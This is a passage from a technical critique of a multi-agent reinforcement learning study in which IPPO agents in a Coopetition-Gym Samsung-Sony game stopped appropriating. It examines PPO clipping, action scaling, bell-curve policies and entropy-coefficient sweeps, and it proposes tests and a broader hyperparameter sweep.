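An experimenter can also test whether zero appropriation is a good strategy without knowing the reward function. They fix each agent's investment at the level it reached in training, make it choose the same *p* in every round, and record what it earns, then repeat this for other values of *p*. Because the agents aren't learning during the test, poor exploration can't explain a poor result, and the returns include any effect of trust or of a hidden exponent.

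Pant and Yu already do this for investment, with a benchmark that includes 101 constant policies, which invest from 0% to 100% of the endowment in steps of one percentage point. The same steps for *p* would give 10,201 pairs of values for the two agents. At 40 rounds per pair, that is about 408,000 rounds per setting, less than half of one million-step training run in the main study. Coopetition-Gym lists the original game's dynamics as deterministic, and if that is still true in the extended game, one episode per pair would be enough.

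To test IPPO's agents directly, the authors could keep one trained agent as it is and replace only its partner's *p* with each constant value. There are four main possibilities:

| How the agent's return changes with its *p* | What it would mean for IPPO's zero |
|---|---|
| Highest at zero | No constant level does better, so zero may be a good strategy |
| Rises steadily | Zero is the worst choice, as the printed formula implies |
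| Falls, then rises above its starting point | Zero is a trap with a better option beyond it |
| Peaks at a moderate value | Some appropriation is best, so IPPO took too little |

The results would also show whether ISAC's agents were closer to the best choice or had made a different mistake. Testing pairs of values would show whether both agents would be better off if both changed, which single replacements cannot show.

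Coopetition-Gym's documentation home page summarises an earlier evaluation of 20 algorithms in ten of the benchmark's games. A constant policy of investing half the endowment earned more than every learning algorithm, which is a clear sign that the learned policies missed something.

Even if zero turned out to be the best constant level of appropriation, a policy that switches partway through an episode might earn more, so such policies would be worth testing. Pant and Yu report that in all five of their team-production games, an independent learner earned more than the best constant policy by changing its behaviour during the episode. In the Samsung-Sony game, an agent might do well to build trust for 30 rounds and appropriate only in the last ten. Pant and Yu already check whether an agent profits at its partner's expense by cutting its investment at various points in the second half of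 an episode, and they found no profitable case in 504 tests. To test late appropriation, they would only have to make the agent start taking instead of cutting its investment.

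## How can a policy-gradient learner settle on zero and miss a better action?

PPO is a *policy-gradient* method, which makes an action the agent took more likely if it did better than expected and less likely if it did worse. An agent that rarely appropriates therefore gets little evidence that appropriating would earn it more reward.

Most IPPO runs at η = 0.50 and β = 0.30 ended at zero, although the printed formula rewards taking at those values. Five mechanisms could produce this result, and several could operate together.

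### One PPO update

A PPO agent improves its policy in five steps:

1. It plays a batch of rounds with its current policy, and records each action and the probability that the policy gave to that action.
2. For each round, it estimates the *advantage* A, which is the return that followed the action minus the return it expected in that situation. A second network, the critic, supplies the expected return.
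3. It changes the policy slightly and computes the *probability ratio* for each recorded action, r = π_new(a) / π_old(a).
4. It looks for changes that raise the average of min(r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A). The clip function replaces any ratio outside the two limits with the nearest limit.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 for several passes over the batch, then discards the batch and plays a new one.

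The sample settings in Coopetition-Gym's documentation use ε = 0.2, so the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose an agent took from the pool with probability 0.10, and taking had an advantage of +2. Raising the probability to 0.11 makes the ratio 1.1 and the action's contribution 2.2. At a probability of 0.12 the contribution reaches 2.4, and raising the probability further doesn't increase it. If the advantage were −2, lowering the probability would increase the contribution only until the probability reached 0.08.

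For a continuous action such as *p*, the ratio compares probability densities instead of probabilities. In the two-dimensional game, the action is the pair (*c*, *p*), and standard PPO computes one advantage for the pair. If Samsung invests well and appropriates nothing in the same round, PPO makes both choices more likely. It takes many rounds with different combinations to separate the effects of the two choices.

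### An action that looks bad early on

Suppose Samsung can choose only *p* = 0 or *p* = 1, and takes with probability *q*. A *softmax* policy, the standard kind for discrete choices, computes *q* from an adjustable score θ:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

If taking earns Δ more than leaving, Samsung's average reward rises with θ at the rate q(1 − q)Δ. With both firms near their equilibrium investments, the printed formula gives Δ = 13. The rate is 3.25 when Samsung takes half the time (q = 0.5), but 0.13 when it takes 1% of the time (q = 0.01). A learner that followed this slope exactly would need about eight times as long to go from 1% to 50% as from 10% to 50%.

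Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that a softmax learner with exact gradients eventually converges to the best policy. But PPO has to estimate the gradient from the rounds it has played, and few of those rounds include a rare action.

Suppose other factors make Samsung's return vary with a standard deviation of 50 units. Although taking is 13 units better than leaving, it will look worse about 12% of the time if Samsung takes 20 times in a batch, and about 28% of the time if it takes only five times. A misleading batch makes Samsung take less often, so the next batch contains less evidence that could correct the mistake.

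In *Beyond Variance Reduction* (2021), Chung, Thomas and colleagues proved that the natural policy gradient, a close relative of the ordinary policy gradient, can settle permanently on a worse action in a choice among three. Whether this happens depends on the *baseline*, the expected return that the learner subtracts from the return it receives. If the baseline is too low, every action seems better than expected, and the learner commits to whatever it tries first. However, in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2023), Mei, Zhong and colleagues proved that the plain sampled gradient converges to the best action in simple one-step choices. Neither proof covers PPO with neural networks and a learning partner. Many PPO implementations also subtract the batch's average advantage, which removes most of the error from a baseline that is too low.

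In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) point to a problem with the usual objective, which scores a policy by its average reward from a single attempt. The best policy under this objective always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. They instead score a policy by the best reward from several attempts. In one of their examples, the first of two actions gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and the second does otherwise. The best policy always chooses the first action under the usual objective, but only 75% of the time when the score is the best of two attempts.

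Nishimori and colleagues built this objective into PPO and tested it on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Their agents scored higher and kept more random policies than agents trained by PPO with an entropy bonus. On Craftax, a larger survival game, the method was only competitive with a well-tuned PPO. So PPO does sometimes lose reward by committing too soon, but both tests used discrete actions and a single learner.

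Early commitment is a weaker explanation for the Samsung-Sony game if the batches were large. Coopetition-Gym's example uses 2,048 rounds per batch. An agent that took in half of them could compare about a thousand rounds with taking to a thousand without, and with the same noise it would almost never misjudge a 13-unit gain. Something else would have to make taking rare or its gain very small before the agent was likely to make that mistake.

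### Limits on how fast a rare action can recover

PPO's clipping limits relative changes in an action's probability, which restricts rare actions more than common ones. With ε = 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise a 1% probability beyond 1.2%. For an action at 90%, the limit would be 108%, so clipping doesn't stop its probability from rising to 100%.

If an action's probability grows by 20% per batch, it takes about 22 batches to rise from 1% to 50%. That is nearly half of a 100,000-step run with 2,048 rounds per batch, but less than 5% of a million-step run. These figures are approximate because clipping removes the incentive to exceed the 20% limit but doesn't strictly prevent it.

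The same asymmetry affects language-model training. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a PPO-style objective in *DAPO* to train a model on mathematics problems and saw its entropy fall quickly. They raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and left the lower one at 0.8, which let unlikely words gain more probability and kept the entropy higher. But a language model chooses among many thousands of words, so unlikely but useful options matter far more there than in a game with two numbers to choose.

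With a bell-curve policy, how far the mean can move per batch depends on the standard deviation. The probability ratio for a value one standard deviation above the mean reaches the 1.2 limit after the mean rises by about 0.2 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 1, the mean can move by about 0.2 per batch. If it has shrunk to 0.05, the mean can move by only about 0.01, so getting from *p* = 0 to *p* = 1 takes around 100 batches.

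Clipping slows both the fall toward zero and any recovery from it. Part of the reason for clipping is to protect a useful action from one misleading batch. Clipping could therefore prolong a collapse in the Samsung-Sony game, but it does not explain why the agents would move toward zero rather than 1.

### A bell curve that extends past the limits

A bell curve has no upper or lower limit, but *p* has to lie between 0 and 1. According to Stable-Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, the advice page of a widely used software library, most reinforcement learning algorithms start with a curve that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Implementers usually clip each draw to the valid range, so a draw of −0.7 becomes *p* = 0 and a draw of 1.4 becomes *p* = 1.

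An untrained agent of this kind would set *p* to exactly 0 in half of all rounds and to exactly 1 in another 16%. Its average *p* would be 0.32.

All draws below zero have the same effect in the game. Raising the mean of the curve therefore increases the average *p* only through draws that land between 0 and 1. If reward rises by *k* for each unit of *p*, it rises with the mean at the rate

k × P(0 < draw < 1)

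This probability shrinks rapidly as the mean falls. For a standard deviation of 1:

| Mean of the curve | Draws above 0 | Expected number in 2,048 rounds | Signal, compared with a mean of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1,024 | 100% |
| −1 | 16% | 325 | 40% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 47 | 6% |
| −3 | 0.13% | 3 | 0.4% |
| −4 | 0.003% | 0.06 | 0.01% |

At a mean of −3, an agent appropriates in about three rounds per batch. At −4, it does so about once in 15 batches. In this dead zone, the agent could earn more by appropriating but almost never does, so it rarely gets evidence of the higher payoff.

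Draws below zero still affect the policy. If a draw of −2.5 comes in a lucky round, PPO makes draws near −2.5 more likely, although a draw of −3.5 would have led to the same play. The mean can therefore wander at random in either direction.

In *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (2018), Fujita and Maeda reduce this noise by treating all draws beyond a limit as a single action. This would stop much of the wandering, but it would not strengthen the signal in the dead zone, because their gradient estimate has the same average as the ordinary one.

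The mean also has to fall below zero. Under the printed formula, reward at η = 0.50 and β = 0.30 rises steadily with *p*, so the learning signal always pushes the mean up. A capture exponent of 5, which would make small amounts of appropriation unprofitable, could push the mean down, but only if the curve were already narrow, because an agent with a wide curve would try enough high values to discover that they increase its reward. For a curve centred at zero, the average slope of Samsung's reward is +0.097*g* with a standard deviation of 1 and −0.057*g* with a standard deviation of 0.2. The sign changes at a standard deviation of just under 0.4.

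*Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) demonstrated related problems in standard PPO. It can become unstable when rewards vanish outside a limited range of actions. It can also get stuck on a mediocre action when high rewards are rare, or when a locally good action lies close to its starting point. Changing the form of the policy or the way PPO limits its updates prevented these failures. The tests were small and designed to expose the problems, so they don't show how often the problems occur.

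Some versions of PPO don't clip draws from a bell curve. Stable-Baselines3 recommends replacing clipping with either a squashing function, which compresses all draws into the valid range, or a Beta distribution, which produces only values between two limits. The IPPO implementation in BenchMARL, a library for comparing multi-agent algorithms, has a setting that squashes draws into the action range.

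Pant and Yu do not state which distribution their IPPO agents used. If the reported *p*\* of 0 is exact, it is some evidence for clipping, because squashed and Beta policies essentially never produce an exact zero. But a squashed policy could produce an average such as 0.0004, which may have been rounded to 0.

### When there is nothing to appropriate

The gain from *p* is proportional to the joint value *g*, so while *g* is near zero, an agent cannot learn that taking benefits it.

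This could easily happen if PPO started with a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and nobody rescaled the investment range of 0 to 100 units. The curve would cover only the bottom few percent of that range. Samsung and Sony would each invest nothing in half of their rounds and about 0.4 units on average. Both would invest something in only a quarter of rounds, and the joint value would average 0.17 units, compared with about 34 at equilibrium.

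| | Start of training, unscaled range | Near equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Average investment per firm | 0.4 | about 34 |
| Average joint value *g* | 0.17 | about 34 |
| Samsung's gain from switching *p* from 0 to 1 | 0.06 | 13 |

Investment has a much larger effect at this stage. An agent that invests one unit instead of nothing gains about 13 units from its own production alone. The variation in the two firms' investments would give Samsung's reward a standard deviation of roughly 7.6 units, making a gain of 0.06 hard to detect. Even with 2,048 rounds, an agent would estimate the wrong direction for changing *p* about 45% of the time.

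Raffin (2025), in *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator*, found a similar mismatch in robot training. The simulator allowed actions from −100 to 100, but fewer than 0.1% of a trained PPO agent's actions fell outside −5 to 5. PPO still learned to make the robot walk because useful actions lay near zero. In the Samsung-Sony game, by contrast, the best investments lie more than 30 standard deviations from the starting point.

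Stable-Baselines3 advises users to rescale continuous actions to the range from −1 to 1 and have the environment convert them back. Coopetition-Gym's training example instead passes the environment, with its original investment range, directly to Stable-Baselines3's PPO. The PPO code on Coopetition-Gym's *Troubleshooting* page also has no rescaling step. The page lists actions that "converge to minimum (0 or near-0)" as a common training problem and attributes this to agents never discovering the benefits of cooperating. It suggests a higher entropy coefficient, longer episodes or a temporary bonus for investing, but does not mention the scale of the actions, which could produce the same symptom.

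This doesn't establish what happened in the two-dimensional experiment, because Pant and Yu describe a separate file, algorithms.py, with their own implementations of the benchmark's algorithms, and those may rescale the actions. The scaling explanation would fit IPPO's poor results in the one-dimensional games, where it often earned less than a random agent. A random agent invests half its endowment on average, while an unscaled PPO agent starts by investing almost nothing. But IPPO could have done badly for many other reasons.

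Even with unscaled actions, the agents should not have stayed near zero investment. The reward for investing more is large, and an agent that raised its investment by 0.2 units per batch would reach 34 units after about 170 batches, or 350,000 rounds. A million-step run would then leave plenty of time to learn about *p*. In a 100,000-step run, the agents would reach only about 10 units each, and Samsung would then gain less than 4 units from full appropriation. The length of the two-dimensional runs therefore matters, but it is unreported.

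During a long period with almost no joint value, the curve for *p* might still drift below zero or become narrow before there was anything to appropriate, and clipping would then slow its return. But random drift should take *p* upward about as often as downward. If each firm had an even chance of drifting below zero, both would end up there in only a quarter of runs. Pant and Yu found zero appropriation in a majority of runs, so drift could explain their result only if something else also favoured low values.

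Unscaled actions could also produce a zero because of how experimenters measure *p*. Coopetition-Gym's example evaluates trained agents with their randomness switched off, so each agent plays the mean of its curve. An agent that had learned nothing about *p* would still have a mean close to 0, and would appear to have chosen not to appropriate. With randomness on, the same agent would average 0.32. Pant and Yu measured *p*\* during training, which suggests that they left randomness on, but they don't say so.

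If the experiment rescaled both actions, an untrained agent would start with an average investment of 50 units and an average *p* of 0.5. The first batch would already produce plenty of joint value, and PPO would have had to move *p* down to zero against the signal from the printed formula.

### A partner that learns at the same time

Non-stationarity can affect *p* only in limited ways here, because under the printed formula Sony can change Samsung's gain from taking only through its own investment, which changes the joint value. If Samsung invests 34 units and Sony cuts its investment from 35 to 5, the joint value falls from about 34 to 13, and Samsung's gain from full appropriation falls from 13 to about 5. Samsung still gains from taking, but the learning signal is weaker.

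Samsung is also unlikely to mistake the effect of a change in Sony's policy for an effect of its own *p*. If both agents update their policies only between batches, Sony's policy stays fixed within each batch, so Samsung compares rounds in which it took with rounds in which it didn't against that same policy.

Sony could change that comparison by reacting within an episode. In Coopetition-Gym's standard games, agents observe each other's latest actions and the current levels of trust. If the extended game also lets them observe *p*, Sony might learn to invest less after Samsung takes. Samsung loses about 22 units in a single round when Sony invests 5 units instead of 35, which is more than the 13 it gained by taking. Settling on zero would then be a sensible response to Sony.

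However, such a punishment also lowers Sony's own reward in the round when Sony carries it out, so Sony would need some reason to learn it. Pant and Yu do not report how either firm's investment responded to the other's appropriation. A punishing partner is therefore the most speculative of the possible causes.

### What the training logs would show

The five mechanisms would leave different traces in the training logs:

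| Mechanism | Expected trace | Evidence in general | Status in this game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early commitment | Rounds with high *p* have negative estimated advantages just before they become rare, and outcomes vary between seeds | Proved for some simple learners | Possible, but less likely with large batches |
| Clipping | Rounds with high *p* and positive advantages often reach the 1.2 limit while *p* rises slowly | Lower entropy in language-model training | Could delay recovery, but does not favour zero |
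| Clipped bell curve | The mean before clipping is far below 0 | Follows from the mathematics | Depends on the unreported action distribution |
| No joint value | Investment and *g* are near zero while the curve for *p* drifts or narrows | Follows from the reward formula | Likely early in training if the actions were unscaled |
| Reacting partner | The partner invests less in the rounds after high *p* | Non-stationarity is well established | No direct evidence |

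Logs of *p* alone would not be enough to tell where the curve is centred, because a clipped curve centred at −0.5 and one centred at −5 can both produce long runs of zeros. Entropy logs would not settle it either, because the entropy of a bell curve depends only on its width. An agent with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −5 would have the same logged entropy as an untrained agent, but would take nothing in virtually every round. The collapse that Pant and Yu call "low-entropy" could therefore have happened while the entropy was still high.

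None of these mechanisms easily explains why IPPO's agents did appropriate something in the narrow band of low η and β. Noise, clipping and a lack of joint value should all interfere more when appropriation brings a smaller gain. Perhaps *p* hardly affected the reward when both parameters were low, and the agents kept some of their initial randomness. This explanation would still require a penalty at higher η that the printed formula does not include.

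## What does raising the entropy coefficient do, and what can a sweep show?

Pant and Yu call IPPO's collapse structural because it persisted when they raised the entropy coefficient. To judge that argument, we need to know what the entropy bonus does to a policy. Its effect depends on whether the agent picks from a short list of actions or samples a number from a normal distribution.

### The bonus with two actions

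Suppose again that Samsung chooses only between *p* = 0 and *p* = 1. It takes with probability *q* and expects to earn Δ more by taking than by leaving the pool alone. With an entropy coefficient of τ, it maximises

qΔ + τH(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of its policy. The best *q* satisfies

ln(q / (1 − q)) = Δ / τ

The left side is the log-odds of taking. If taking looks one unit worse than leaving (Δ = −1), an agent with τ = 0.20 has log-odds of −5 and takes 0.7% of the time. With τ = 1, it takes 27% of the time.

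| Entropy coefficient | Taking looks 0.1 units worse | 1 unit worse | 13 units worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 0.05 | 12% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 0.20 | 38% | 0.7% | under 0.001% |
| 1.0 | 48% | 27% | under 0.001% |
| 5.0 | 50% | 45% | 7% |

The first four coefficients are the ones Pant and Yu tried. The last column uses 13 units because that is what Samsung would gain by taking at η = 0.50 and β = 0.30, according to the printed formula. An agent that mistook this gain for a loss of the same size would need a coefficient of about 2.8 to keep taking in even 1% of rounds.

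The entropy bonus matters most while the agent's estimate is wrong. Once Samsung correctly estimates that taking gives a higher return than not taking, its best policy takes more than half the time at any entropy coefficient.

PPO computes the entropy bonus from the policy's probabilities, so the bonus pushes up the probability of a rare action even in batches where the agent never tries it. But the push weakens as the action becomes rarer. At *q* = 1% and τ = 0.20, the bonus adds only 0.009 to the slope that moves Samsung's score θ, whereas a correctly estimated gain of 13 units would add 0.13.

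The bonus also doesn't depend on how much the agent knows about each action. Nishimori and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between an action that always pays 2 and one that pays 1 on average. They raised the second action's highest payoff from 1 to 10 and made that payoff rarer, so the average stayed the same. The best policy under an entropy bonus chose the second action with the same probability in every case. So in the Samsung-Sony game, the bonus would not make an agent try appropriation more often just because the agent had little evidence about that action.

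Undirected randomness can still help. In the survival game Craftax, Nishimori and colleagues' standard PPO agents earned 9.31% of the maximum reward without an entropy bonus and 11.66% with a coefficient of 0.01.

### How reward size changes the coefficient's effect

The best *q* depends on Δ/τ, so multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing the coefficient by ten. A coefficient of 0.20 is strong in a game where actions differ in value by 0.1 units and negligible in one where they differ by 13.

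Many PPO implementations automatically divide the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation, so the gap between two actions matters only relative to the other variation in returns. If that standard deviation is 50 units, a gap of 13 becomes 0.26. At a coefficient of 0.20, an agent that wrongly estimated taking to be 13 units worse would then still take in 21% of rounds. That is about 440 times in a batch of 2,048 rounds, so the agent should soon correct its estimate.

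Pant and Yu do not report whether their IPPO normalises advantages. If it does, their highest coefficient may have been a strong test of the idea that agents gave up too early on taking. Otherwise, all four coefficients may have been too small to have much effect.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), a study that trained PPO to adjust an evolutionary search algorithm while it ran, shows how much reward scale can matter. It reports that PPO with scaled rewards kept trying varied policies throughout training but had trouble converging within a reasonable training budget.

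### The bonus with a bell curve

The entropy of a bell curve with standard deviation σ is

H = ln σ + 1.42

The mean does not appear in this formula. In many PPO implementations, σ is a learned parameter that doesn't depend on the game state, so the entropy bonus raises σ without moving the mean.

This is a problem for an agent whose curve for *p* has drifted into the dead zone below zero, where clipping turns almost every draw into *p* = 0. The bonus can bring some draws back above zero only by widening the curve. For a curve with a mean of −5:

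| Standard deviation | Draws above 0 | Expected number in 2,048 rounds | Average *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003% | 0.0006 | 0.0000 |
| 2 | 0.6% | 13 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 16% | 325 | 0.14 |

At a standard deviation of 5, the agent appropriates in about a sixth of its rounds, which would give it plenty of evidence that appropriating increases its reward. But its mean is still −5, so its average *p* of 0.14 comes entirely from randomness. Researchers who only checked whether average *p* had risen above zero would wrongly conclude that the agent had escaped the collapse. Also measuring *p* with the randomness switched off would prevent this mistake.

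The zeros at a coefficient of 0.20 are puzzling if Pant and Yu measured *p* with randomness on. Under the printed formula, a wider curve would also increase the reward of a clipped agent whose mean is at or below zero, because draws above zero raise the reward and draws below zero don't reduce it. Both the entropy bonus and the reward should therefore have widened the curve. If it stayed narrow, possible reasons include noisy updates, short training and a penalty for appropriation that the formula leaves out.

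Logged entropy doesn't show where a curve is centred, and it may not reveal that a curve is narrow either, because an agent in this game draws two numbers and standard PPO adds their entropies. If the standard deviation for investment grows from 1 to 20 while the one for *p* shrinks from 1 to 0.05, the total entropy stays the same, although the agent has almost stopped varying *p*.

If a policy can only produce values between 0 and 1, as with a Beta distribution, the bonus instead pulls its average *p* toward 0.5, because the most random such policy spreads *p* evenly over that range. If reward fell by one unit as *p* rose from 0 to 1, the policy that maximizes reward plus the bonus would average about 0.01 at a coefficient of 0.01 and 0.19 at a coefficient of 0.20. So even if zero gave the highest reward, the average *p* of such agents should rise visibly with the coefficient, unless appropriation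 reduced their reward by far more than one unit.

### What Pant and Yu tested

Pant and Yu ran their sweep, which they call an "exploration-budget diagnostic", to answer the objection that IPPO collapsed only because its default entropy coefficient was too low. At η = 0.50 and β = 0.30, they trained IPPO with coefficients of 0.005, 0.01 (the default), 0.05 and 0.20. Most runs at each coefficient ended at *p* = 0. They conclude that the collapse is structural and "not attributable to insufficient entropy regularization".

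Written out in full, with the steps they leave unstated, the argument is:

1. If too small an entropy coefficient caused the collapse, a large enough one would prevent it.
2. A coefficient of 0.20 is large enough.
3. Most runs still collapsed at 0.20.
4. So too small a coefficient did not cause the collapse.
5. No other reasonable change to IPPO's settings would prevent it either.
6. So the collapse is structural.

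The sweep is good evidence against the objection that the default entropy coefficient was slightly too low. If IPPO had needed two or five times as much entropy regularisation, most of the runs with higher coefficients should not have got stuck.

Pant and Yu also had good reason to test entropy first. *TUC-PPO* (2025) studies a variant of PPO in a public goods game, where agents on a grid decide whether to contribute to shared pots. It found that the entropy coefficient largely determined whether cooperation emerged, while the learning rate, discount factor and critic loss weight made little difference within their usual ranges.

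Their two higher values also reach a range that has worked well elsewhere. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) studied two-player games with hidden information. Over 7,000 training runs, PPO and two similar methods matched or beat four algorithms designed for such games. The best average results came with entropy coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas the defaults in seven popular libraries range from 0 to 0.01. The common belief that methods such as PPO are unsuited to these games may therefore come partly from settings carried over from single-agent problems.

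*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) describes a similar case in a four-player card game. Without an entropy bonus, PPO often put more than 90% probability on a single play, even in the game's ambiguous opening. A coefficient of 0.05 gave the best results, and higher values did worse.

If IPPO's trouble in the Samsung-Sony game were of the same kind, a coefficient of 0.05 or 0.20 might well have fixed it. This is evidence for Pant and Yu's view. But the agents in these studies chose from a list of actions, where the bonus directly raises the probability of neglected ones. The effect of a coefficient also depends on the size of the rewards, so 0.20 may be a much weaker setting in the Samsung-Sony game than in a card game.

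### Was 0.20 high enough?

The closest comparison for the range of coefficients is *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (November 2025). In it, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues swept IPPO's entropy coefficient in three games where all the agents receive the same reward. They wanted to know whether agents from separate training runs could play together. Agents that train together often develop private conventions, which fail with a partner that learned different ones.

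In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, a modest increase in the coefficient almost eliminated the problem:

| Players | Entropy coefficient | Average score with training partners | Average score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
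| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 24.09 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

Earlier researchers had reported that IPPO agents from different training runs played Hanabi very badly together, and had designed many specialised algorithms to avoid this. Forkel and colleagues largely removed this apparent flaw in IPPO by raising the entropy coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05. With two players, their ordinary IPPO beat all of the specialised algorithms.

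In Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, scores with unfamiliar partners could keep improving as the entropy coefficient rose to 0.50. Earlier Overcooked studies that Forkel and colleagues knew of had used values between 0.005 and 0.1. A sweep that stopped at 0.20 would have missed part of the improvement.

In Yokai, a memory-based card game, agents from different runs became compatible only when the entropy coefficient was so high that they could not learn to play well.

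Sweeping Pant and Yu's range would therefore have revealed the effect in Hanabi but only part of it in Overcooked. Failing to coordinate is a different problem from failing to appropriate, so these results don't show which coefficient the Samsung-Sony game needs. They do show that the coefficient needed varies a lot from game to game.

Forkel and colleagues also proved that every fully cooperative game of this kind has an *entropy threshold*. Above it, a learner with exact gradients and a separate score for each action in each situation reaches the same policy wherever it starts. An earlier version of their theorem also covered learners that estimate gradients from samples, but they withdrew that part after finding a mistake in the proof.

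The theorem doesn't cover games with conflicting interests or Gaussian policies, but small examples in the same paper suggest how high a threshold can be. In a one-round game with payoffs between −2 and 2, the threshold was between 1.0 and 1.2. In a guessing game where a correct answer paid 10 and a wrong one cost 10, agents from different runs still used incompatible conventions at a coefficient of 7.9 but were fully compatible at 8.1. If IPPO used unnormalised rewards in the Samsung-Sony game, where taking changes Samsung's reward by 13 units a round, a coefficient of 0.20 would be tiny by comparison.

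A much larger sweep in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) covered 14 entropy coefficients for PPO, from 0 to 32. It tested each coefficient with and without reducing it during training, and with and without reducing the learning rate, for 56 combinations.

Very high coefficients have drawbacks, though. In *TUC-PPO*, agents with coefficients above 0.1 needed a larger return on contributions before they all cooperated. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, PPO with high coefficients kept fluctuating even with more training.

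A high coefficient can also change which action is best, because it makes the partner more random. In a version of Forkel and colleagues' guessing game, one player can give up 8 units of reward to show the other the correct answer, which is worth 10 if the other player gives it. With a high coefficient, the second player answers wrongly so often that the first stops revealing the answer. The agents then choose a safe option that earns 1, although the best policy that doesn't rely on a private convention earns 2.

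### What "a majority" can hide

Pant and Yu do not report how many runs they trained at each coefficient, or how many of those collapsed. If they trained 30, as in the main grid, "a majority" could mean anything from 16 to 30 collapsed runs.

| Entropy coefficient | Runs at zero, if entropy has no effect | Runs at zero, if it has a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 0.01 | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
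| 0.05 | 28 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| 0.20 | 29 of 30 | 16 of 30 |

These numbers are invented, but both columns fit the published description. If entropy had no effect, a difference as large as 30 against 16 would arise by chance only about once in 60,000 comparisons. Such a difference would also suggest that a somewhat higher coefficient might free most of the runs.

Pant and Yu treat the sweep as one of their "statistical gates", tests that need few resources and that they run before making a claim about a mechanism. Their rule is to write only the claim that the test supports, and they followed it strictly with the dip tests. By the same rule, the sweep supports the claim that raising the entropy coefficient to 0.20 did not prevent most runs from collapsing at η = 0.50 and β = 0.30, but not the claim that the collapse is structural.

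### One setting of the game

Testing at η = 0.50 and β = 0.30 is useful because the printed formula rewards taking more strongly there than in most of the grid, which makes a collapse to zero especially hard to explain as good play. But Pant and Yu apply their conclusion to the whole grid, which includes five settings where the formula makes zero the best choice and a band where IPPO agents took a nonzero amount. Entropy might have different effects in those settings.

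Results from other tasks make this a serious possibility. *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested entropy bonuses on three tasks in which a simulated robot hand handles objects, and found that the bonuses' effect on performance varied significantly between tasks.

Raising the entropy coefficient can help or hinder cooperation within the same game. *MAPPO-LCR* (2025) swept six values of MAPPO's entropy coefficient, from 0 to 0.5, in a public goods game played on a grid. Agents in half the grid began by contributing nothing. When the game multiplied contributions by less than five, cooperation emerged only with coefficients above 0.01, because randomness helped the agents leave a state in which almost nobody contributed. When it multiplied contributions by more than five, high coefficients slowed the agents' progress toward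 full cooperation.

This is also a direct example of an entropy coefficient determining which behaviour PPO-style agents settle on in a social dilemma. Those agents had two actions and a shared critic, so the same may not happen to IPPO agents. But the example shows why a result at one setting of a game may not hold at another.

### One hyperparameter

A hyperparameter artefact is, by definition, much easier to find than to rule out. One reasonable configuration in which IPPO's agents learned to appropriate would show that the collapse was an artefact. Failures at four different entropy coefficients leave all the other hyperparameters untested.

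Pant and Yu kept those settings fixed. In their main study, they used the defaults from the original papers where possible and did not tune for individual games. They used matching settings in the two-dimensional study. This is a fair way to compare many algorithms, but a weak basis for claims about what an algorithm cannot do. ISAC also had an advantage because it adjusts its own entropy coefficient during training.

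The entropy coefficient may matter less than several untested settings, including action scaling, policy type, the initial mean and spread of *p*, batch size, learning rate and training length. For example, if unscaled actions left the agents with almost no joint value to capture, more randomness in *p* could not have changed that.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) shows that the most influential hyperparameter can depend on the algorithm and the task. In 54 Atari games, it was the learning rate for every algorithm. In 57 continuous-control environments, it varied by algorithm, and for one algorithm it also varied by task. Tuning only the learning rate and a few other standard settings could therefore miss the hyperparameter that matters most. The amount of tuning could even change which algorithm performed best. These algorithms learn from stored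 datasets, so their rankings may not carry over to PPO, but any claim that no setting would help could still be wrong because the search was too narrow.

Hyperparameters can also interact. In Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues found that agents with a simple network needed much higher entropy coefficients than agents with a memory to become compatible with partners from separate runs. A coefficient that fails with one network might therefore succeed with another, and a sweep that changes only the coefficient can't show this.

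### A sweep that could separate the two readings

Rudolph and colleagues' design is a good starting point for a sweep. For each game and algorithm, they tested 50 random combinations of hyperparameters with three seeds each. They then retrained the five best combinations with ten new seeds, so that lucky runs in the search wouldn't inflate the final results.

For the Samsung-Sony game, each of the 50 IPPO configurations would combine:

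- an entropy coefficient of zero or a random value between 0.001 and 32, chosen on a logarithmic scale;
- a constant coefficient or one that falls to zero by the end of training;
- a random learning rate, batch size and length of training;
- scaled or unscaled actions, and normalised or unnormalised advantages;
- a clipped bell curve, a squashed bell curve or a Beta distribution;
- a starting value of *p* near 0, 0.5 or 0.9.

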